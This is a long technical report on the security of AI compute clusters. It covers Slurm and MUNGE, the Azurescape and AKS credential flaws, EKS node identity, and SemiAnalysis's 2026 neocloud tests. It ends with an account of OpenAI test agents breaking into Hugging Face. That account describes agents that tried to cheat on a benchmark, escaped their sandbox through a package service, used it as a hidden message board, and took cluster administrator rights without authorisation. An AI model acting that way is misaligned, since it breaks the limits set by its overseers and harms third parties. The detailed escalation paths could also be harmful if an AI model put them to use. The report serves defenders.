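The deal matters because many large computers depend on Slurm. NVIDIA says Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, and that SchedMD's hundreds of customers include cloud providers and AI companies. NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open source and to support other companies' hardware.

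The purchase gives NVIDIA little new power over clusters that use its chips. NVIDIA's drivers already run with high privileges on every node of those clusters, so a malicious driver update could do as much damage as a malicious version of Slurm. The change is greater for clusters that use other companies' chips, because those clusters may now depend on NVIDIA for software that runs as root on every node. An attacker inside NVIDIA might now also be able to corrupt both the drivers and the scheduler.

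Slurm's open-source licence offers some protection because outsiders can inspect the code and continue developing it independently. But customers often run copies that a cloud provider has compiled and packaged in an image. CoreWeave, for instance, gives its Slurm releases their own version numbers. Inspecting the public code would not reveal a change made while building the image.

NVIDIA did not acquire MUNGE, which Lazard describes as the work of a single developer for more than 20 years. Most Slurm clusters therefore still rely on a small project outside NVIDIA's control to protect their most powerful key. Switching to Slurm's built-in authentication would end that dependence, but clusters would then rely on software from NVIDIA, which often supplies their chips and drivers too, to protect the key.

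## Two flaws in Azure's managed container services

On most Slurm clusters, an intruder with root on one node can read a key that gives control of every other node. Kubernetes gives each node its own identity with limited rights, so taking over one node should not be enough to take over the cluster. In 2021 and 2024, security researchers found ways around that limit in two of Azure's managed container services. Microsoft fixed both flaws, but researchers described similar weaknesses in Azure and AWS in 2026.

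### Azurescape: from one container to a shared cluster

Azure Container Instances (ACI) runs containers for customers who do not want to manage machines or a cluster. The customer supplies a container and Microsoft chooses where to run it. In 2021, many of these containers ran on Kubernetes clusters that Microsoft shared among customers. Each customer had its own node, but a single control plane directed all the nodes in a cluster.

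*Finding Azurescape* explains how Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went from one of these nodes to control of a whole cluster. The team started with permission to run a container, which any Azure customer had.

The researchers first ran a container designed to identify the software that had started it. That software was runC, the standard program for starting containers, in a version from October 2016 with at least two publicly known flaws that let a program break out of its container. The researchers had already written a demonstration attack for one of these flaws in 2019, and using it gave them root on the node.

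Microsoft had planned for such a breakout. ACI treated the node as the boundary between customers, and the researchers found no other customer's containers on their node. A firewall blocked them from neighbouring nodes. They could still use their node's credentials to list the cluster's contents, about 100 customer pods on about 120 nodes.

The Kubernetes software dated from 2017 and 2018, so the researchers tried to exploit a known flaw in those versions. The attack failed because Microsoft had moved the vulnerable task to its own program, called the bridge, and fixed the flaw there. The bridge ran commands in containers for the customers who owned them.

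While investigating the failure, the researchers noticed that the bridge attached its own token, a string of text that proves a program's identity, to every command it sent to a node, even though the nodes accepted these commands without any proof of identity. An attacker who controlled a node could therefore obtain the token by asking Azure to run a command in the attacker's own container.

Anyone with the token could run commands in every pod in the cluster, including the API server's pod. The researchers ran commands in that pod and gained cluster administrator rights. An attacker could then have run commands in other customers' containers and stolen their secrets and private container images. The bridge needed broad rights because it served every customer, but it had no obvious need to run commands in the API server's pod.

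The takeover covered one cluster, not the whole of ACI. Unit 42 estimated that Kubernetes hosted about 37% of new ACI containers at the time, with a few dozen clusters in each region. But an attacker could have reached more clusters by starting more containers, since the researchers' test containers landed on several.

### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft changed the bridge so that it no longer sent its token to nodes. The researchers then found another route to administrator rights. The bridge looked up each node's address in a record that the node itself could edit, and did not check that the entry was a valid address. The researchers altered the entry to make the bridge run a command in the API server's pod. Microsoft fixed this by making the bridge check the address.

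A newer version of runC would have stopped the breakout the researchers used, but not the next one to be discovered. The more serious mistakes were in the bridge, which Microsoft had written and kept up to date.

Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reported that an investigation had found no unauthorised access to customer data. The company notified customers whose containers had shared a cluster with the researchers' containers, and advised them to revoke any privileged credentials they had placed in ACI before 31 August 2021. It told other customers they did not need to act.

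Unit 42 knew of no real attacks either, but gave the same advice to all ACI customers and told them to check their access logs. That was safer because the runC flaw had been public since 2019, and neither company disclosed how long the bridge had been sending out its token.

Another team escaped from an ACI container in November 2021 because some types of container still ran on an old version of runC. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) reports that the team also tried to take over the cluster but could not reach other customers' resources. Microsoft updated runC in January 2022, and the team stopped there. The team's failure to reach other customers' resources is some evidence that the boundary around each node worked once the bridge no longer exposed credentials.

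### The node credentials in Azure Kubernetes Service

Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) gives customers their own clusters. In *"WireServing" Up Credentials* (2024), McClendon, McNamara and Paullus of the Google-owned security firm Mandiant described a flaw that let an intruder in one AKS pod read the secrets of pods throughout the cluster.

The flaw concerned how a new node joins a cluster. The node needs a certificate to prove its identity to the API server, but must first show that it is entitled to one. AKS nodes did this with a bootstrap token, which Azure delivered inside the node's setup script.

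Azure encrypted the script, but a program that could contact WireServer, an internal Azure service, could get both the script and its decryption key. The security firm CyberCX had published this method in May 2023. McClendon and colleagues found that ordinary pods could use it on AKS clusters that used "Azure CNI" for the network and "Azure" for the rules that restrict traffic. The intruder had to be able to run commands in a pod, but did not need root access there or a way to escape the container.

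With the bootstrap token, the intruder could request a certificate in the name of any existing node, and AKS approved the request automatically. Kubernetes limited each certificate to the secrets of that node's own pods, but the intruder could request one for each node in turn and so collect every secret that a running pod used.

Microsoft fixed the underlying problem before the researchers published, but the researchers do not explain how. They recommend network rules that let pods contact only the services they need, which would have prevented the attack.

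Mandiant also contrasts AKS with Google's GKE. Since January 2021, new GKE clusters have by default required each node to prove its identity with a virtual security chip. An intruder needs root on a node to use its chip, and can then obtain a certificate only for that node. Google owns Mandiant, so the comparison is not neutral, but Microsoft has since moved in the same direction.

AKS nodes can now join a cluster using their identity in Microsoft's Entra ID instead of a fixed token. In July 2026, Microsoft was still making this method the default one region at a time. Microsoft says a node can still join with a bootstrap token if the new method fails, so customers should still keep pods from reaching the service that delivers the setup script.

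### RunCommand: an administrator's token on an ordinary node

AKS's RunCommand feature lets administrators run commands on a cluster without a direct network connection to its API server, which is useful for clusters kept off the public internet. In *AKS RunCommand Vulnerability Enables Cross-Cluster Privilege Escalation*, Zamir (2026) found that Azure started a temporary pod for each command and put the administrator's own access token inside it.

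In Zamir's tests, RunCommand pods always ran on the nodes that customers use for their own programs. An intruder with root on one of those nodes could wait for a RunCommand pod to arrive and copy its token, while the administrator saw the command finish normally. An intruder who already had cluster administrator rights could pause the pod and take the token on any node.

Azure did not tie the token to any cluster or machine, so it worked on every AKS cluster in the company that the administrator was allowed to use. If the same person administered a test cluster and the main training cluster, a break-in on the first could lead to control of the second, provided the intruder could reach the second cluster's API server over the network.

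Microsoft changed RunCommand for all AKS clusters, apparently by making it use an identity that the customer assigns to the cluster. The customer now decides how much access a stolen token could give, and should limit that identity's rights to one cluster.

RunCommand and the ACI bridge had the same basic weakness. In both, a Microsoft service sent a powerful credential to a node that an intruder might control. RunCommand did so almost five years after Azurescape, on clusters that belonged to a single customer.

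### Amazon EKS: the node's identity is open to its pods

AWS has not fixed a comparable weakness in EKS because it does not consider the weakness a flaw. Every AWS virtual machine can get temporary credentials for its cloud identity from a metadata service, an internal address that supplies information about the machine. On a standard EKS node, pods can contact this service too. Schutzwerk's *Breaking Namespace Isolation on EKS via AWS Authentication Design* (2026) shows that a program in any such pod can use these credentials to obtain the node's Kubernetes identity and then read the secrets of every other pod on that node.

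Many companies divide a cluster into namespaces, named sections with separate permissions for each team. In Schutzwerk's second scenario, an attacker has stolen the account of a developer who can work in only one namespace. The attacker can still use that account to start a pod on every node, repeat the theft on each and collect secrets from all the teams.

Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had already demonstrated the weakness in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service*. They used the node's identity to request tokens for the Kubernetes accounts of other pods on the same node. In their test, one of those accounts had cluster administrator rights, and they used it to take over the cluster. They then added an outside AWS account to the cluster's access list, which would let an intruder return even after the customer had removed the node's own permissions. In an update to their article,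 they report that an AI agent used the same path in an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

AWS told Schutzwerk that EKS was working as intended. It had given a similar answer in 2025, when the security company Trend Micro reported that intruders could steal credentials from Pod Identity, an EKS feature that gives pods cloud identities. According to CRN's *AWS' EKS Kubernetes 'Critical Security' Flaw Exposes Credentials, Says Trend Micro*, AWS called this expected behaviour within the node's "trust boundary" and the customer's responsibility.

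AWS's position is consistent, since Kubernetes has to trust a node with its pods' secrets. But AWS's default setting gives ordinary pods the node's powers. Customers can change the setting so that the metadata service's replies do not reach pods, although programs that rely on the service may stop working. AKS has a similar option. Microsoft warns that it does not apply to pods that use the node's own network connection, and the AWS setting has the same gap. Training jobs sometimes use that connection for speed, so they may still have access to the metadata service when a customer has blocked it for other pods.

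### Other reports from 2026

Azure's backup service for AKS, which needs cluster administrator rights to work, is the subject of a dispute over an even easier route to those rights. *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup* (O'Leary, 2026) reports that someone with permission to manage backups, but no rights in Kubernetes, could turn on backups for a cluster and make Azure grant the service administrator rights. That person could then copy the cluster's secrets through a backup or restore malicious programs into the cluster.

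Microsoft told the news site BleepingComputer that the attack required existing administrative privileges and that the company had not changed the product (Sharma, 2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*). In May, O'Leary found that the attack no longer worked and that Azure now made several additional permission checks. Those checks are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement, though the evidence for them comes from O'Leary's own tests.

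Microsoft has also disclosed AKS flaws that required no authorised access. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-33105* (2026) attributes one to a faulty permission check and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. In another, described in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56163* (2026), a critical function did not authenticate its callers. These two flaws may have been more dangerous than the RunCommand flaw, but Microsoft has published too little for outsiders to tell what an attacker could have reached.

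No equally serious public finding about GKE seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Earlier, Unit 42 showed that an intruder who controlled GKE's logging program could combine its access with the powers of an optional networking add-on to gain further rights in the cluster. Google fixed this in December 2023.

### What carries over to a dedicated cluster

| Weakness | What the attacker needed first | Could it affect a dedicated cluster? |
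|---|---|---|
| Azurescape | An ordinary Azure account | Only if the cluster shared its control plane with other tenants |
| AKS bootstrap token | Control of any pod, with certain network settings | Yes, until Microsoft's fix |
| AKS RunCommand | Root on a node, or cluster administrator rights | Yes, until Microsoft's fix |
| EKS node identity | Control of a pod that can reach the metadata service | Yes |

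Azurescape began with a container on a cluster shared by many customers, and a dedicated cluster doesn't accept other customers' containers. Microsoft also gives each AKS cluster its own control plane, as AWS does with EKS. But ACI customers had dedicated nodes, which did not protect them once the researchers controlled the shared API server. A developer renting dedicated nodes should therefore ask whether the control plane is dedicated too, because some smaller providers still share theirs among customers.

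The other three weaknesses did not depend on there being a second customer. If one training job filled a dedicated cluster, a pod in that job would probably already have access to the checkpoints, so an intruder there would gain little from the other pods' secrets. As with a shared Slurm key, the danger is greater when researchers also try out new code on the cluster, because an intruder who got into a minor experiment could obtain the training job's storage keys.

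Developers can avoid storing such keys by giving pods temporary cloud identities, but an intruder with a node's identity can request Kubernetes tokens for the pods on that node and exchange some of those tokens for cloud credentials. The AKS bootstrap flaw probably let an intruder do this too, without running anything on the training nodes.

Nobody has shown that a real attacker used Azurescape or the AKS bootstrap flaw. Neither research team tried to steal a model, so their tests do not show whether a customer would have noticed terabytes of weights leaving the network. Neither team broke into the systems that Microsoft uses to manage its clusters as a whole. The Azurescape researchers controlled one of Microsoft's own clusters, while the AKS flaw exposed secrets but did not by itself give control of the API server.

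An intruder on a well-run cluster should at least have to break out of a container before getting root on a node. In follow-up research on Kubernetes platforms, Unit 42 found that on half of them a breakout had been enough to take over the whole cluster, because every node held credentials equivalent to an administrator's. The providers have removed the built-in cases, but add-ons can bring the problem back. Trinh and Nguyen found that cert-manager, a common add-on for handling certificates, had the right to create pods, which opened a path to full control.

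New ways to break out of containers keep appearing. In November 2025, Microsoft released new node images because of three flaws in runC, the program that had been out of date in ACI. In April 2026, it warned of a Linux flaw that let an unprivileged pod gain root on its AKS node. New nodes started with the fix, but Microsoft did not patch existing nodes while they were running. A developer who put off the image upgrade to avoid interrupting a training run would have left those nodes open to attack.

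## The 2026 security tests of smaller GPU clouds

Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Unlike AWS and Azure, some of them serve many customers from one Kubernetes control plane. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested what one customer of such a neocloud could do to the others, and *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the results. Neocloud customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, although frontier labs generally rent bare machines.

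### How SemiAnalysis ran the tests

The tests ran from April to July 2026 on 32 clusters that 25 providers had supplied for ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. They checked the installed software against lists of versions with known flaws, and examined how each provider had set up its network, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers about the parts of the system that customers cannot inspect.

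Every flaw the testers used was already public, some for more than three years, so a criminal renting the same clusters could have found the same openings. The testers wrote most of their demonstration code by hand or with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download. The leading commercial models refused much of the work, and some open ones did too. Nanos and colleagues present these refusals as an obstacle for defenders. The refusals would also slow an attacker, but evidently not by much, since the testers built their most serious demonstration in an afternoon.

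SemiAnalysis told each provider what it had found, explained how to fix it and allowed 90 days before publication. Every provider met the deadline, either by confirming in writing that it had made the repair or by letting the testers verify it. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis also told that provider's current and prospective customers and investors. This probably sped up the repairs, but it was heavy pressure from a firm that sells research on these companies.

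### One cluster beneath many control planes

One provider used vCluster, an open-source program that makes a single Kubernetes cluster look like many. The company that develops it, also called vCluster, published a reply to the findings. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains the two ways to run the program:

- With Shared Nodes, all the nodes belong to one underlying cluster. Each tenant gets a separate control plane, but the tenants' containers run on the same pool of machines.
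- With Private Nodes, each tenant's control plane has its own nodes, which other tenants' containers cannot use.

vCluster tells providers to use Private Nodes when customers need strong isolation from one another. This provider had chosen Shared Nodes.

The testers first saw the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on nodes and the resources of the physical machines. They then found three worse problems. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, including the program that manages the AI chips for every tenant. The network rules did not block traffic by default. The kubelet on every node had a public internet address, so outsiders could contact it directly.

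Together, these problems created three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its containers. To test one of them without harming a customer, the testers had the provider create a second tenant for them, then ran code in it from their first tenant.

One of the real tenants was a company that sells access to open-weight AI models. Its model weights were already public, but an intruder could have read its users' prompts and changed the answers. Some users let coding agents carry out a model's instructions automatically, so the intruder could have used altered answers to run commands on their computers.

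Reserving some of the cluster's nodes for one developer would have helped with only part of this. An intruder who broke out of a container elsewhere would not have landed on that developer's machines, but the reserved nodes would still have had kubelets on public addresses and faulty network rules. The underlying cluster's control plane would also still have managed them, as it did the separate nodes in Azurescape. Nanos and colleagues do not specify which of the three methods they used, so it is unclear whether reserved nodes would have stopped the demonstration. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* tells customers that, within Kubernetes, only the cluster itself is a strong security boundary.

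The provider also moved machines from one tenant to another without reinstalling them. A developer could therefore have received a "dedicated" node containing malicious software left by an earlier tenant.

Private Nodes would have given much better protection, but according to vCluster, each tenant's API server and etcd still run in a pod in the provider's own cluster. An intruder with cluster administrator rights there could probably enter that pod and use the API server to start containers on the tenant's dedicated nodes. EKS control planes run on separate virtual machines, so an intruder who broke out of one would face a stronger barrier to reaching another.

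The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months, mainly by updating vCluster and following its instructions. vCluster confirms that it helped the provider change its design before the article appeared. This is useful corroboration, though the company has an interest in blaming the configuration and sells products that automate the safer design.

The mistake is easy to make. vCluster reports that most providers know that tenants need separate control planes, but often think policies are enough to keep tenants' programs apart on the nodes. CoreWeave, which SemiAnalysis now places in its highest tier, once used Shared Nodes too, and spent years building its own Kubernetes service to replace them. Sharing also saves money. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes sharing physical machines between tenants as a trade-off between security and full use of the hardware.

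### A monitoring key that could read every tenant's data

A second provider used two common monitoring programs: Prometheus, which collects and stores measurements from machines, and Grafana, which displays them as charts. The testers had rented four nodes, but their Grafana page also showed another customer's machine.

The provider corrected the page, and the testers looked at how it worked. Grafana was fetching its data with a Prometheus key that could read every tenant's logs and metrics. The provider had separated tenants only in the dashboard's display, so anyone who took the key from the dashboard and queried Prometheus directly could see every tenant's data. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the tests took place. The provider fixed the problem within a week of SemiAnalysis reporting it.

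The key gave no control over any node and no access to checkpoints. But the measurements alone could tell an outsider a lot about a training run:

| Data the testers could see | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| How busy each chip was | When a run starts, stops or fails, and how many chips it uses |
| Traffic between chips in a server | Whether the chips are working together on one model |
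| Storage used in each folder | When a run saves checkpoints, and roughly how big they are |
| Slurm project names and Kubernetes pod names | Code names, teams and the software in use |
| Number of requests to a model and its response times | How many people use the model and how well it performs |
| Firewall and switch measurements | When a large transfer would stand out least |
| Names of resellers' customers | Who is renting chips through another company |

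The storage figures could reveal the size of a developer's next model, which is one of its better-kept secrets. At two bytes per weight, a terabyte holds about 500 billion weights. Training checkpoints also contain other data, so the estimate would be rough, but a rival could refine it using the number of chips and the length of the run.

A thief planning to steal the weights would learn from the monitoring data which tenant had the valuable cluster, which folder was growing and when the run was likely to finish. The data also revealed other tenants' Cockpit servers, which administrators use to manage Linux machines through a web page. These servers may have had a serious flaw that became public in 2026, but the testers did not try to exploit it because they had no suitable machine of their own. If the servers were vulnerable, an intruder could have used the monitoring data to find them and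 attack them next.

Programs sometimes write passwords and keys into their logs by mistake, so exposing the logs could have been more dangerous than exposing the measurements. Nanos and colleagues do not report finding any credentials in the logs.

Dedicated nodes would not have protected a tenant, because the provider collected data from every tenant's machines in one store. Data from a developer with a thousand dedicated nodes would have been stored beside data from a customer with one. The queries went to the provider's server, so the other tenants' audit logs would probably have contained nothing unusual. The provider could have prevented the leak only by limiting each key to one tenant's data or giving each tenant a separate store.

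### A provider's key with root on every node

At a third provider, the testers could log in as root on the nodes they had rented, which is normal when a customer rents whole machines. The provider confirmed that it had set up a shared root login across the cluster, and that its own infrastructure key gave access to every node without a password.

Providers have good reason to hold such a key during setup, when they have to install drivers, test the network and replace failed parts. But if the key still works after the customer arrives, the provider's staff and anyone who steals the key have root on the whole cluster. Root gives them access to any mounted checkpoints and, on a Slurm cluster, to the MUNGE key.

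The testers discovered this without an exploit, and an intruder with the key would not need one either. The intruder would need a network connection to the nodes, but the testers found no active firewall on the machines themselves. Neither Slurm nor Kubernetes would record the login. The node's own login log might, but an intruder with root could delete the entry, leaving no record unless the node had already sent a copy elsewhere.

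The shared login was a separate danger because it could let an intruder who gained root on one node move to the others without the provider's key.

Dedicated nodes don't protect against a permanent root key, because the key opens the customer's own machines. They could even give the customer false confidence, since it would have every node to itself while an outside company could still enter all of them. Such a key also lacks the limits that AWS and CoreWeave place on their own staff, unless the provider controls and records its use in some other way.

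If the key also worked on other customers' clusters, which is not known, one theft could have exposed all of them. The provider also told the testers that it had not finished preparing the cluster for normal use, and blamed the rush for a missing network setting. It may have intended to remove the shared login or its own key before handing the cluster to a paying customer, but Nanos and colleagues do not report that it said so.

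### Outdated software at small and large providers

The testers also found faults in network fabrics, network cards and server management controllers, but the most common problem was old software. At several providers, they broke out of a container by exploiting a 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the program that gives containers access to AI chips. One of the toolkit's helper programs runs with root privileges before a container starts. It accepted a setting from the container's image, so a malicious image could make it load an attacker's code.

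NVIDIA had already fixed the flaw, but these providers had not installed the update. The breakouts gave the testers root on a virtual machine, and they did not try to escape from the virtual machine to the physical server. Where each customer had a separate virtual machine, that barrier still protected the other customers. On a dedicated cluster, the flaw would matter if a researcher ran a container image from an untrustworthy source, since the image could take over the node.

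Large providers had lapses too. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks for runC and NVIDIA's toolkit, but the NVIDIA driver was too old in the Slurm and Kubernetes environment that SemiAnalysis tested. An unnamed smaller provider failed all four version checks that SemiAnalysis published for comparison.

Only a few of the neoclouds had an automatic system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software once a month or less often. Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that pays outsiders who report flaws. AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle have formal programmes for such reports, so outside researchers have more reason to examine these larger clouds, whose flaws are therefore more likely to become public.

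### How far the findings apply

The article's title says "most", but the article does not state how many providers had serious flaws. Each of the three main findings comes from a single provider. The findings show that some companies renting out AI clusters make these mistakes, and the monitoring case involved real customers' data, but they do not give a failure rate for the 25 providers, let alone for the 323 that SemiAnalysis tracks.

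The sample could make smaller GPU clouds look more or less secure than they are. Providers that hand over a cluster for rating presumably expect to do well, so the least secure providers may not have taken part. But a cluster that a provider assembles in a hurry for testers may be less secure than one it has prepared for a large customer.

SemiAnalysis does not name the providers in its three main findings. This protects their customers during repairs, but developers cannot tell whether their own provider was among them, and outsiders cannot check the details. None of the tested providers appears to have replied in public, with one partial exception from an earlier round of tests. In April 2026, a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about other customers' machines being visible on its network. The team said engineers had fixed the fault by the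 end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected the date of the test. The provider objected to the damage to its brand, which suggests that the finding was accurate.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in publishing a dramatic article. It sells neocloud data and consulting, and only paying readers can see the article's last part, on what the findings mean for chip makers. But its claims are specific, and the providers it tested could have contradicted a false one. The technical findings are therefore more trustworthy than the title's claim about the whole industry.

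### The ClusterMAX ratings and later reports

The full ratings followed on 23 September in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to 19. CoreWeave and Nebius received the highest rating, Platinum, and Google Cloud and Oracle received Gold. Azure, which had held Gold when the security article appeared, fell to Silver.

The ratings do not show that the other 58 providers are insecure. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists ten criteria, including security, price, storage and the availability of chips. SemiAnalysis also rates providers against each other and raised its standards in this round. A medal is also weak evidence of good security, because a provider's strengths in other areas might make up for a security flaw.

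A customer's experience gives some support to the security findings. Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, reports a social media post by Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. Wendell had evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one secure enough for customers' work. That one was apparently Nebius, which Databricks had chosen as a supplier. Wendell wrote that some of the others lacked a "basic understanding" of how to isolate tenants or protect a data centre. Wendell did not name the providers that failed or give technical details, so the post is weaker evidence than the tests, but it comes from a buyer whose interests differ from SemiAnalysis's.

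After the security article appeared, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in a post, which Nanos and colleagues reproduce, that AI agents that escape human control will try to take over a neocloud so that they can run more copies of themselves. Such agents would want the chips more than any customer's data. The provider's root key and the exposed kubelets would also help them, because both could let an intruder start programs on machines that other people pay for.

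By the end of November, SemiAnalysis was warning that neoclouds and companies that run models for others had become targets. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at two companies that serve AI developers, Lightning AI and Fireworks. The Fireworks breach also affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. The list does not include how the attackers got in, so we cannot tell from it whether they used weaknesses like those in the tests.

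## The Hugging Face intrusion: administrator rights taken by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator rights on its Kubernetes clusters, though no person had told them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

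An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. Redwood Research, which investigated independently, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

### From an uploaded dataset to root on a node

Hugging Face runs programs, called workers, that process the datasets its users upload. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence of events. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its local files, including production credentials. By 16:07 UTC, agents had used a second flaw to run commands on a worker, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

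Each worker was a pod in a Kubernetes cluster. From inside the pod, an agent obtained the node's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, the route that AWS does not consider a flaw. The limits on each node's identity still worked at this point. When a GPT-5.6 agent tried the credentials, Kubernetes let it read the details of that node and its pod but refused wider lists and secrets.

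A storage driver, the add-on that attaches disks to pods, gave the agents a way around those limits. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an agent requested the driver's tokens from Kubernetes through the normal procedure and received tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agent used that permission to create a pod with administrative powers and access to the node's file system, which gave it root on the node.

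No rule in the cluster rejected pods of this kind, and Dark Perimeter, a security podcast, credits Hugging Face with openly admitting this. Such a rule would have been most useful at this point because, as far as the published accounts show, the driver's identity could create pods but could not change the cluster's policies. The agent therefore could not have used that identity to remove the rule first.

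OpenAI confirms that the agents used this method to get root access on at least one production node, while Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the number at 11.

### Movement between clusters

The agents then read the clusters' stored secrets. One secret object held 136 production keys, according to Intelliway. The agents found a key to Hugging Face's private company network and a credential for the tool its staff use to reach their Kubernetes clusters.

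Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used the second credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with full access to its host in one connected cluster and another pod in a second. In under 13 hours, they had gone from running code in one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which the agent used only to read an inventory, and access to the pods in the others. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face went further and said the agent held cluster administrator rights on two clusters within one second. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI is describing what the agent did and Hugging Face is describing what the credential allowed. The trackr.live article also reports that several clusters shared this credential and that it belonged to Kubernetes'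 most powerful built-in group. A developer who separates experiments from training by giving each its own cluster would lose most of the benefit if one credential gave access to both.

The agents used the network key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, and through it they reached code repositories closed to outsiders. Keeping an API server off the public internet would then have done little to stop them.

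### What they read and what they left alone

| Target | What the agents obtained or did | Limits the companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Read five, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym | No other customer datasets affected |
| Customer records | Read operational data about search queries | No other customer records read |
| Production credentials | Took keys for databases, cloud accounts, the private network and staff messaging | Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials |
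| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one | Nobody merged or released the change |
| Public models and published software | Nothing reported | No evidence of tampering |

The customer figures come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

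Neither company reports that the agents took private model weights. This is weak evidence that the weights were safe, because the agents were looking for test solutions and had no use for a model. One file they took was a 731-megabyte dataset, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the intrusion does not show whether Hugging Face would have noticed terabytes leaving its network.

### Detection and removal

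Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The intrusion took place over a weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after a worker's secrets were first exposed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

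According to trackr.live, the agents' pods kept recreating themselves across the 11 nodes, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and introduced stricter rules on which pods its clusters accept.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but partly through luck. The agents had worked from a machine they had taken over in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own records. A careful human intruder would probably not have left such logs behind.

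Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

### Why AWS's protections did not apply

AWS seems to have run the control plane of the cluster where the intrusion began. trackr.live and Dark Perimeter identify that cluster as an EKS cluster, and Intelliway reports that the agents listed Hugging Face's EKS clusters. Hugging Face also uses other clouds, so other companies may have operated some of the connected clusters.

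The agents presented valid credentials, and EKS accepted them as it should. Nothing published suggests that the agents broke into AWS's own systems or found a flaw in the API server. AWS's restrictions on its staff, which NCC Group reviewed, limit what an AWS employee can do to a control plane. Neither those restrictions nor the encryption of etcd would stop someone who enters with the customer's identity.

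AWS chose the default that lets ordinary pods obtain their node's credentials, while Hugging Face was responsible for the storage driver's permissions, the missing rule and the credential that several clusters shared. A provider could not safely correct all of these weaknesses on a customer's behalf, because some legitimate storage and monitoring programs need the same powers. But it could ship stricter defaults that stay in place unless a customer deliberately relaxes them.

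### The package service that became a way out of OpenAI

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no direct connection to the internet, so the agents should not have been able to contact Hugging Face. But programs often need software packages, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and many research jobs used the same credential to access it.

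In May, agents in training runs discovered that they could leave files for one another in the Artifactory store, and they began using it as a message board. By 26 May they had also found a way to make Artifactory send requests to internet addresses of their choice. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about network scanning, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

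The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known routes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The repairs had fixed particular flaws, but untrusted jobs could still connect to a service that had its own route to the internet. On 10 July an agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on the rebuilt message board, where agents working on other tasks picked them up.

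Artifactory also supplied container images. From 9 July, an agent stored an altered image there under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. If one had, the agent's code would have started on another machine without the agent having to break into it, much as an altered setup script would on a HyperPod or CycleCloud cluster.

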